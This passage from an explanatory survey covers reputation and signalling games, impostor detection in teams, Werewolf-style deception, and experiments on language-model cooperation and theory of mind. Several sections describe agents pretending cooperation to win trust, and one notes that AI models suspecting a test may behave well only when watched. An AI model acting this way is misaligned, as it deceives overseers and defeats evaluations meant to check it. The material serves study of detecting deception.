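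Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts rationally, changing his behaviour only where that makes sense given what he believes about Alice. Suppose he is certain that she will always play 1. He would do equally well by always playing 1 or by threatening to abandon her if she plays 2, but the threat makes his strategy more complicated, so he won't make it if he prefers the simpler of two equally good strategies. If he instead thinks she is equally likely to favour 1 or 2, he has a good reason to adapt to her choice, which is what she needs him to do.

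Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest limiting how many levels of reasoning about each other the partners use, much as Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents consider only three. These assumptions would exclude the strange partners in the theorem, but they don't offer an algorithm that provably works under them. Rational adaptation also helps Alice only if Bob shares her goal, which an observer among unfamiliar agents may still be trying to find out.

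Alice could also watch Bob with other partners before she moves, like the newcomer that Loftin and colleagues studied. If Bob treats all partners alike, she could see from his first move with someone else whether he starts with 1 or 2, and then make the right first move.

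## Whether cooperative behaviour shows a cooperative agent

If Bob wanted Alice's trust and knew she was watching, his behaviour with other partners would mislead her. An agent that gains from being trusted has a reason to look cooperative whatever its altruism level, so an observer may see only cooperation and still learn nothing about what the agent wants.

### Paying for trust

Two rounds are enough to show the problem. In the first round, an agent can pay 1 to help the observer. The observer then decides whether to trust the agent in the second round, where a selfish agent would take 3 for itself and leave the observer with a loss. It is worth paying in the first round if

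−1 + 3 × [P(trusted if it gives) − P(trusted if it keeps)] > 0,

so a selfish agent gives whenever giving raises its chance of being trusted by more than a third.

Suppose cooperative agents always give, and the observer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish. If the observer needs only a 40% chance that the agent is cooperative to trust it, it will trust anyone who gives. A selfish agent then gives too, and ends up 2 ahead. Since both types give, which game theorists call pooling, the gift leaves the observer's belief at 50%. The types act differently only in the last round, when the selfish agent has no more trust to earn.

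If the observer instead needs at least a 75% chance that a giver is cooperative before trusting it, the selfish agents can't all give. A gift would then leave that chance at 50%, so the observer would trust nobody and selfish agents would gain nothing by giving. But if no selfish agent gave, a gift would prove that the giver was cooperative, the observer would trust every giver, and selfish agents would start giving again. In equilibrium, selfish agents give a third of the time, which makes a giver exactly 75% likely to be cooperative, and the observer trusts a third of givers, which makes a selfish agent's expected gain from giving equal to what it gives up.

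If the gift cost 4, it would work like the joining fee described earlier. No selfish agent would pay 4 to gain 3, so the types would separate completely.

| Situation | Selfish agents that give | Chance that a giver is cooperative | Chance that a refuser is cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift costs 1, observer needs 40% | 100% | 50% | Nobody refuses |
| Gift costs 1, observer needs 75% | 33% | 75% | 0% |
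| Gift costs 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A more trusting observer therefore learns less from the same gift.

### The reputation argument

In longer games, pooling can last for nearly the whole interaction. In the prisoner's dilemma from the tit-for-tat examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If two selfish players know how many rounds they will play, both defect in the last one. Defecting in the round before then loses them no future cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for a while.

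Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt is enough to explain this. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. In fact he is selfish and can do as he likes. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If Bob defects just after Alice has cooperated, he gives himself away, because tit-for-tat never does that. Both players then know that he is selfish, and they defect for the rest of the game.
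2. Before that happens, Alice can cooperate until Bob defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this earns her on average at least 2qn − 1 points more than constant defection would.
3. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, his score stays within 5 points of hers, so he shares in that gain.
4. A defection wins him a few points once and costs him all his later gains. When enough rounds remain, he does better to go on playing tit-for-tat.

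With these payoffs, "enough" means more than 6/q + 2 rounds. If q is 10%, Bob is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain, however long the game is. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Alice could watch him play tit-for-tat for 938 rounds and still think there was a 10% chance that he was a genuine tit-for-tat player. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. In one example, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although it should happen only in the last one.

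Bob's pretence can lead to cooperation even if it doesn't deceive Alice. Suppose she knows that he is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He still plays tit-for-tat, hoping to fool her, and she acts as if he had fooled her because she earns more that way. Both would look friendly to an outsider, though neither cares about the other.

The result depends on what kind of player Alice thinks Bob might be. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. If only one player might be like this, both defect throughout. If each thinks the other might be, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also never start cooperating.

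People do seem to build reputations in this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller varied whether people could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic. The results strongly supported the reputation model. But reputation probably doesn't explain all cooperation. *Cooperation Without Reputation* notes that people also share in dictator games, where the other party cannot respond.

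### When the types come apart

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how a pretence like this ends, using a reputation for toughness as their example. A firm operates in several markets, and in each one in turn, a different rival decides whether to enter. A strong firm likes fighting rivals, while a weak firm loses 1 each time it fights. A rival that enters gains 0.5 if the firm gives way and loses 0.5 if the firm fights. Rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the firm is strong. The table shows what a weak firm does if a rival enters.

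| Markets left | Belief that the firm is strong | Chance that a weak firm fights | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

With 100 markets, the first 97 rivals all stay out, and nobody learns anything about the firm. From then on, a weak firm sometimes gives way, which reveals that it is weak, so each fight becomes evidence of strength. In the last market, only a strong firm fights.

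False cooperation is hard to detect from only a few interactions, because these usually come at the start of a relationship, when a pretender has the most to gain from continuing to pretend.

### Twenty-five language models in ten-round games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) looked for these patterns in 25 language models from seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions across 38 games, ten of which were about cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma above. Each prompt gave the rules, the history so far and the total number of rounds, which was usually ten. Letters such as J and F stood for the options, so no label hinted at cooperation. Every model played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, Grim and constant defection, and 16 of the models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other.

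The table gives the share of cooperative choices, averaged over the cooperation games and all opponents.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
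| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of all games through round nine and never in round ten, much as the reputation argument predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pattern fell between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

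The middling cooperation rates in later rounds are partly due to the opponents, some of which always defected. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, which is close to tit-for-tat.

Suppose an observer knows that its partner is Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 Nano, and considers each equally likely. If the partner cooperates in round one, the probabilities become 53%, 46% and 1%, which nearly rules out GPT-5 Nano, the constant defector. Cooperation in round eight does little to separate the other two, because Claude cooperates 62.5% of the time in that round and Gemini 54.1%. On its own, it would move an observer from even odds between them to only 54% in favour of Claude. Cooperation in round ten would rule out Gemini, but by then the observer has also made its own last move.

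Reading the partner's reasoning would not have given much warning either. The Gemini 3 models' explanations often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "defect" in round ten. An observer would have predicted its partner's behaviour better by knowing which model it was and looking up that model's record. But such records go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations.

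In this game, an observer that always cooperates gets 27 points from a partner that defects only in the last round and 30 from one that never defects. The loss is small because every round has the same stakes. If the last round were worth 20 times as much as the others, the late defection would take away most of the observer's gains from the partnership.

A defection in the last round doesn't show hostility, or even complete selfishness. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ to an agent and defecting is worth 5, so an agent that reasons correctly cooperates at the end only if its λ is above two thirds. Someone who cares half as much about a partner as about themselves would defect, and so would most people, given the λ of roughly 0.11 in Stanley and colleagues' experiment. Affonso thinks the models that cooperated to the end may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts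 that they may not have worked backwards from the last round. The larger models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual figures are rough.

### An impostor in the team

Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumed that teammates cooperate fully. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, knew of only one earlier study that had included hidden opponents. They add that an agent may need to treat an adversary quite differently from an unskilled partner, although both hold the team back. Robust training like Kazari and Dán's can limit the damage, but a team may still want to know which agent is causing it.

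do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *It Is Among Us*, developed a method called BAE that looks for one impostor while the agent is busy with its own work. The agent knows that exactly one teammate is an impostor, and starts by suspecting them all equally. It plans by simulating many possible futures. In each simulation it casts one teammate as the impostor, choosing more suspicious teammates more often, and assumes that this teammate will do whatever hurts the team most. The simulations give every action a value Q for the team, and the agent takes the likelihood of an action by the impostor to be

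P(action | impostor) = 1 − Q(action) / (sum of Q over all actions).

In their example, going left is worth 0.891 to the team and going right is worth 0.321. The likelihoods are then 26% for left and 74% for right. If two teammates go left and the third goes right, the probability that the third is the impostor rises from 33% to 58%.

The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true impostor in a game about collecting boxes on a grid.

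| Setting | Guessing | BAE | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teammates, small grid | 50% | 76% | 53% |
| Two teammates, larger grid | 50% | 61% | 51% |
| Four teammates, tasks one agent can do | 25% | 35% | 27% |
| Four teammates, mostly shared tasks | 25% | 31% | 27% |

BAE did better than guessing in every setting, though its lead over the rival methods on the larger grid with two teammates could be due to chance. Two rival methods matched teammates to known types, including a predefined impostor type. Another updated its estimates only when a teammate finished a task, and because the impostor never finished any, it stayed at 50% or 25%.

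Even so, a probability of 31% is not much to act on when there are four suspects, and the agent in these tests already knew its teammates' skills and habits. When it also had to estimate those, it gave the true impostor a probability of 27% to 30% in tests with four teammates.

Part of the weakness may lie in the formula. If there were five actions, four worth 0.891 and one worth 0.321, taking the harmful one would raise suspicion of the third teammate only from 33% to 37%. The formula also leaves out how likely an honest teammate is to take each action. If honest teammates go left 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 93% probability that the third teammate is dishonest after going right, compared with the formula's 58%. If honest teammates go right 60% of the time, perhaps because they misjudge where the boxes are, the probability is 48%.

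do Carmo Alves and colleagues report that BAE struggles when all the teammates keep taking the same actions, which is pooling again. Their impostor made little use of this. It worked against the team from the start and did not consider that anyone might be looking for it. One that collected boxes until it had the team's confidence would be much harder to find.

### Votes, claims and accusations

Hidden-role games do give impostors a reason to hide. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, but the villagers don't. The werewolves kill a player each night, and each day everyone talks and votes on whom to remove. In Avalon, players choose teams for missions that the hidden evil players want to fail. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out that researchers know every player's true role in these games, so they can measure exactly how often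 other players detect it.

An observer in these games can't just look for lies. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) notes that players on both sides of Avalon may lie, so finding a deceptive message is a different task from finding an evil player. An evasive answer may also contain nothing false, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes research suggesting that language models deceive mainly by being evasive.

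How much to trust a claim depends on who makes it. Suppose a third of the other players are werewolves, villagers' accusations are right half the time, and werewolves only accuse villagers. An accusation from someone who is 80% likely to be a villager is then right 40% of the time. That is above one third, so the accusation should slightly raise suspicion of the accused. An accusation from someone who is only 30% likely to be a villager is right 15% of the time, so it should lower suspicion.

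Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, tested whether models reason like this. They took 1,224 suspicions and accusations from Werewolf games and asked 40 versions of open-weight models how each message changed their view of the accuser and the accused, on a scale from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards werewolf). Before the messages, the models already rated true werewolves as more suspicious than villagers, by 0.8 points for the smallest models and about 1.3 points for those with more than 10 billion parameters.

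| Accuser | Change in suspicion of the accused, all models | Same, models of 30 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted villager | +0.94 | +0.96 |
| Trusted werewolf | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Distrusted villager | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| Distrusted werewolf | +0.14 | −0.12 |

The larger models gave less weight to players they already distrusted, but a werewolf who had won their trust could direct their suspicion as easily as an honest villager could. Some of that is unavoidable, since a model can't tell which of the players it trusts is lying. But the models also tended to trust a player more after that player accused someone, so a werewolf could look helpful just by making accusations. The largest model tested had 120 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may be harder to fool.

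In July 2026, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, reported what happened when they kept track of suspicions outside the model. Their system gave each player a probability for every role of every other player. After a claim, vote or death, it changed the log-odds by

weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source,

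with values that the researchers had set by hand. In nine-player games with three werewolves, the villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games when the agents couldn't see these beliefs and 39.0% when they could.

The beliefs were less accurate than that result suggests. When only the villagers' side could see them, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. The villagers' side also won more often when only the werewolves could see the beliefs (31%) than when only the villagers' side could (25%), which is hard to explain if the benefit came from better detection. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The witch, a player on the villagers' side who can poison one suspect, did seem more cautious with the beliefs. Without them, the witch used the poison 29 times and hit an innocent player 22 times. With them, the witch used it 11 times and hit an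 innocent player four times.

A win rate also can't show whether a model is good at detecting deception or at deceiving. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having leading models play both sides of Werewolf in about 31,000 games and estimating each model's skill in each role separately. A model that detects deception well is a useful partner, but one that deceives well may look just as helpful until it has a reason to stop cooperating.

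### What pretence costs

One reply is that an agent pretending to be cooperative must make sacrifices to build its reputation, often repeatedly, and the observer benefits from them. A hostile agent loses more by pretending than a selfish one does. If the giver of a gift gives up 1 and the other party gains 3, an agent with λ = −1 experiences the gift as a loss of 4. It will pretend only if the trust it gains later lets it do harm that it values more than this loss.

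High stakes can also expose an agent that is only pretending to be cooperative. If such an agent can take 10 now, it will not hold back to protect trust worth 3. But the observer then finds this out by losing the 10, unless it can set up a temptation that looks real but is harmless.

An observer can also watch when the agent doesn't expect it, since a selfish agent may cooperate if it expects to be seen. Suppose the agent gains the observer's trust if it is seen giving, loses that trust if it is seen refusing, and is unaffected if it isn't seen. A selfish agent that thinks it will be seen with probability w gives if w is greater than 1/3. If it expects the observer to check half of its choices, it gives every time, and the checks don't show that it is selfish. If it expects checks on only a fifth, it refuses every time, and a single check shows that it is selfish.

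Hidden checks work worst when trust is most valuable. When the prize is 300, a selfish agent gives even if it thinks the chance of being watched is only 1%. AI models that suspect they are being tested pose a similar problem, since their good behaviour may show only how they act when they think someone is checking.

An agent's behaviour in the final round is the most revealing, but it comes too late to help a partner the agent has betrayed. It can still help the agent's next partner if the record is public. An observer could also run a small project to its end, watch what the agent does in the last round, and only then offer it a larger one. This works only if the agent believes that nothing will follow the small project. If a selfish agent would lose 1 point by cooperating once more and gain 30 from the larger project, it will keep cooperating as long as it thinks the chance of another offer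 is greater than 1 in 30.

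## Whether language models act on what they infer about their partners

Recognising whether a partner is honest or pretending benefits an observer only if it acts on that knowledge. People usually do, so someone who expects an opponent to play rock in rock-paper-scissors will play paper. But a language model can correctly predict rock round after round and still choose its own moves almost at random.

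Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference a "knowing-doing gap".

Most tests of theory of mind in language models ask questions about a story. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A model passes if it answers that Sally will look in the basket. It never has to act on that answer, for instance by telling Sally where the marble is. Psychologists can accept this limit when they test people, because a person who knows what Sally believes will normally consider it when dealing with her. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume the same of a language model,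 because its predictions about an agent may not affect how it treats that agent. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues add that models may have seen similar stories in training, so a correct answer is weak evidence even of the ability to predict.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues had open-weight models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table compares each player's regret, measured against the best possible play, with the regret it would have had by always playing the best reply to its own prediction.

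| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Random play has a regret of 1 per round, so Llama-2 70B did barely better than chance against a partner it could predict 97% of the time. The tabular learner is a simple program that records how well each move has worked after each result of the previous round, and treats untried moves as promising. Its total regret over 100 rounds was about 8 points, compared with 97 for Llama-2 70B. Playing the three moves equally often is this game's equilibrium strategy and protects against any opponent, but here it meant missing easy points against a predictable partner.

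Mixtral's accuracy also depended on how the researchers obtained its predictions. It was right 96.7% of the time when they read its prediction directly from its next-word probabilities, but only 33.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when it had to reason in writing first.

Riemer and colleagues then told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, so the model didn't need to predict it. They also added the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The partner again always made the same move.

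| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3: payoffs, history and partner's next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| The same, with an instruction to maximise its reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| The same instruction, but no history | 1.28 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| The same instruction, but no payoffs | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Tabular learner: neither payoffs nor partner's next move | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

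The tabular learner had the lowest regret in every game, although it had to learn everything by playing. Without the history, Llama-3 lost more often than it won at rock-paper-scissors, even though it had access to the move it had to beat. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3 did much better when the researchers left out either the history or the payoffs, so part of its difficulty was combining the two.

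A model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, did about as well as the tabular learner with these unchanging partners. Oddly, it chose better than it predicted. In rock-paper-scissors it predicted only 64% of moves correctly, and following those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.54, but its actual regret was 0.07. With partners that played a version of tit-for-tat, it beat the tabular learner in the Battle of the Sexes, with a regret of 0.05 against 0.47, but did worse in the prisoner's dilemma. There its regret was 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the tabular learner, even though it predicted 89% of its partner's moves correctly.

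These games lasted much longer than the encounters an observer may have with a stranger. Riemer and colleagues found that describing the moves in terms that drew more on a model's existing associations helped it in the early rounds but could stop it from ever settling on a good response to its partner.

### A word game with a partner and an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a game in which players have to think about two listeners at once. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and Eve both try to guess the code, Bob using the keywords and Eve using the hints and codes from earlier turns. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice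 or Eve guesses right twice, and win if they survive eight turns.

Simple programs that choose and decode hints by measuring how similar words are outperformed teams of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. This comparison favours the programs, because two copies of a program share the same word associations and so can decode each other's hints. The programs did badly with unfamiliar partners. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between human pairs and a model playing Eve, then replayed the human hints with different players as Bob.

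| Player in Bob's role | Games won | Bob's wrong guesses in ten games |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 17% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 17.3 |
| Word-similarity program (Word2Vec) | 0% | 20 |

Ten games are few, and the people giving the hints had chosen them for a human partner and couldn't adjust them for a model.

Lupu and colleagues also asked models about the other players during the game. A model playing Alice gave its hints and then had to predict Eve's guess. Every model tested except Llama 3.1 70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would get the code right, but she did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints to go on and a one in 24 chance of being right. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. The predictions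 were poor, and there is no sign that they affected the choice of hints, since a model that really expected Eve to guess the code should have chosen different ones.

In another task, a model playing Eve guessed the keywords, learned the real ones, and then had to say what it or another eavesdropper would have guessed beforehand. Most models recognised that the earlier guess would have been wrong, but none reproduced it more than 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was slightly better at recognising the mistake than the newer reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

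Newer models gave worse answers on some of these tasks, but Claude 3.7 was the best model at playing the game with and against people. Question-and-answer scores can understate a model's practical ability as well as overstate it. Claude 3.7 and o1 are old models as of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that models are still getting worse.

### Answering the partner or repeating oneself

If a model uses what it learns about its partner, its moves should depend on what the partner does. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured this in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games in which each of five models played a copy of itself. "Reciprocity" is how much more likely a model was to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. "Persistence" is the same difference for the model's own previous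 move. Tit-for-tat would score 1 for reciprocity and 0 for persistence.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

For all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own last move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner cooperated.

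However, high persistence doesn't prove that a model is responding to its own last move. Han and colleagues told half the players that they were cooperative and the other half that they were selfish, then combined their games. Suppose half of all players always cooperate and the rest always defect. No player responds to earlier moves, but in the combined record each player's cooperation always follows its own cooperation, so persistence is 1. Combining the games may account for much of Qwen's score, because its cooperation rate was 68 to 91 percentage points higher when the prompt told it that it was selfish, depending on the size of the payoffs.

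Prompts can strongly affect how models behave. Han and colleagues tested versions of a game in which every payoff was multiplied by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 between versions. This scaling doesn't change the best strategy. Across the versions, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude's from 37% to 45%. When the payoffs were smallest, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative.

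Four of these models are smaller, cheaper, or open-weight, so their low reciprocity may not carry over to every large model. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to its opponents much as tit-for-tat would. But that study used different prompts and fixed opponents, so model size may not explain the difference.

### When a longer record reduces cooperation

More evidence should help an observer that uses it well. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer history of play helps language models cooperate. The seven open-weight models were Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-4-Scout-17B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of the same model played four games with each other. Each game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round, up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none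 to 80.

Models tended to defect when they were shown no earlier rounds. Showing them two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but showing them more than a few lowered it again in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | Cooperation when seeing 2 rounds | When seeing 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, contributing to a shared fund | 82.6% | 45.8% |
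| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more whatever the length of the record.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the decline. The decline was also often smaller when the models were asked to choose without writing out their reasoning. When they did write it out, models that kept cooperating referred more to future gains, while the others focused more on past moves and risk.

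To test whether this style of reasoning mattered, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of thinking ahead to future rounds. When given an 80-round record, the trained model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points, although the examples came from only one of them. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may simply have strengthened a habit of cooperating.

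The experiment measured how often models cooperated, not how accurately they judged their partners. Suppose a partner defects for ten rounds and then cooperates for ten. An agent that sees only the last two rounds finds a perfect record, while one that weights all 20 rounds equally expects cooperation half the time. The short record leads to a better prediction if the partner has really changed. But if the partner instead betrays every tenth round, an agent that sees two rounds will find a perfect record 80% of the time and won't notice the pattern. Whether a longer record helps therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives to old events. In these games, both players received the longer record, so one player's reaction to an old defection became new evidence for the other.

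### Giving a model beliefs to work with

Designers might try to close this gap by having a model write down its beliefs about others before it acts. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this in a simulated city. Three agents had to keep its districts healthy, one by delivering food, one medicine and one security. In some versions, agents wrote down what they expected the others to do. In others, they wrote down their beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked these for contradictions. The rest used both steps or neither.

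The researchers ran all four versions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did well with or without the extra steps, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did comparatively badly in every version. Predicting the other agents sometimes helped the more capable models coordinate, but weaker models often predicted wrongly, which made their coordination worse. The task also made partners easy to judge, since all the agents shared a goal, knew each other's roles and announced their plans.

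Writing down a belief can't help much if the belief is wrong. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) could check this in *Beyond Successful Play* because they knew exactly what the language model's opponents believed. In their hide-and-seek game, two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match, and the hider wins a point if they differ. The opponents were programs that estimated what the model would do next, and the more sophisticated ones also reasoned about how the model was learning from them.

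GPT-5.4 was poor at inferring from the record of play what its opponent expected. Its reports had an average squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for answering 50% every time. Asking for these reports didn't reliably improve its predictions of the opponent's next action.

Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true estimate in place of its own report. It still had to work out what the opponent would do and how to respond. It chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. The content of the belief mattered, since true beliefs reduced its expected regret by 0.30 points per decision compared with beliefs shuffled between decisions. Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule could turn the supplied number into a choice, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 reasons about other minds in general.

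Asking a model to state the opponent's strategy, likely action and best reply before choosing gave mixed results in live play. Against an opponent that modelled another learner, GPT-5.4 earned 9 more points over 50 rounds as the hider but showed no clear improvement as the seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B earned 27 to 32 fewer points against win-stay-lose-shift, although its prompts also differed in other ways.

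A model can also learn to play better without learning to predict its opponent. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves against the same kind of opponent, its average score as the seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3. In a separate test on recorded games, a model trained on similar examples still predicted the opponent's next action less accurately than if it had always guessed 50%.

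### Separating the possible explanations

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes functional theory of mind as behaviour consistent with modelling other agents, updating those models and using them to make decisions. A language model may respond badly to a partner because it infers too little or because it doesn't use what it infers. It may also have a fixed tendency to cooperate, or react to details of the prompt unrelated to the partner.

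The older models in Riemer and colleagues' tests mainly failed to act on what they inferred. If Mixtral had always played the best reply to its own predictions in rock-paper-scissors, it would have avoided about 90% of its regret. GPT-5.4's mistakes seem to come more from the inference itself, since 16 of the 18 disappeared when it received the opponent's true belief. This suggests that newer models make better use of what they know, but the two studies used very different opponents, and one that always plays rock is easier to predict than one that reasons about the model's next move.

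A habit of cooperating can't explain the results in rock-paper-scissors, which has no cooperative move. It also doesn't fit well with Llama-3's results in the prisoner's dilemma, where removing the history greatly reduced the model's regret, because a fixed habit should have continued without the history. Such a habit may matter more for models that cooperate even in the last round of a game. Prompts clearly had large effects in Han and colleagues' experiments, so it is risky to draw conclusions about a model's character from one version of a game.

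None of these explanations accounts for the possibility that GPT-5.4 had too little evidence. It made its 54 decisions in games of only ten rounds, and even an ideal observer couldn't have been certain of the opponent's beliefs. A predictor did better from the same records, so they contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted, but the predictor had been trained on this task with these kinds of opponent.

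A better experiment would add an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule to the same few rounds. Researchers could give the model different amounts of help with the same decisions and measure how its regret changes. This table uses invented figures to show the calculation.

| What the model receives | Regret per round | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| The record of play | 0.50 | |
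| The record and the ideal observer's prediction | 0.30 | Weak inference: 0.20 |
| The record and the partner's true probabilities | 0.20 | Too little evidence: 0.10 |

The remaining regret of 0.20 would come from failing to choose the best reply to a known partner. The researchers could test whether a habit of cooperating was responsible by repeating the test with payoffs that make cooperation the best reply in half the games and defection in the other half. A model with such a habit would do badly only in the games where defection is the best reply. Rewording the rules and rescaling the payoffs would show how much of the regret depended on the prompt.

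Such a test would be most useful with the newest models. GPT-5.4 is probably the most capable model in the experiments described here, and stronger models may infer more from the same few rounds.
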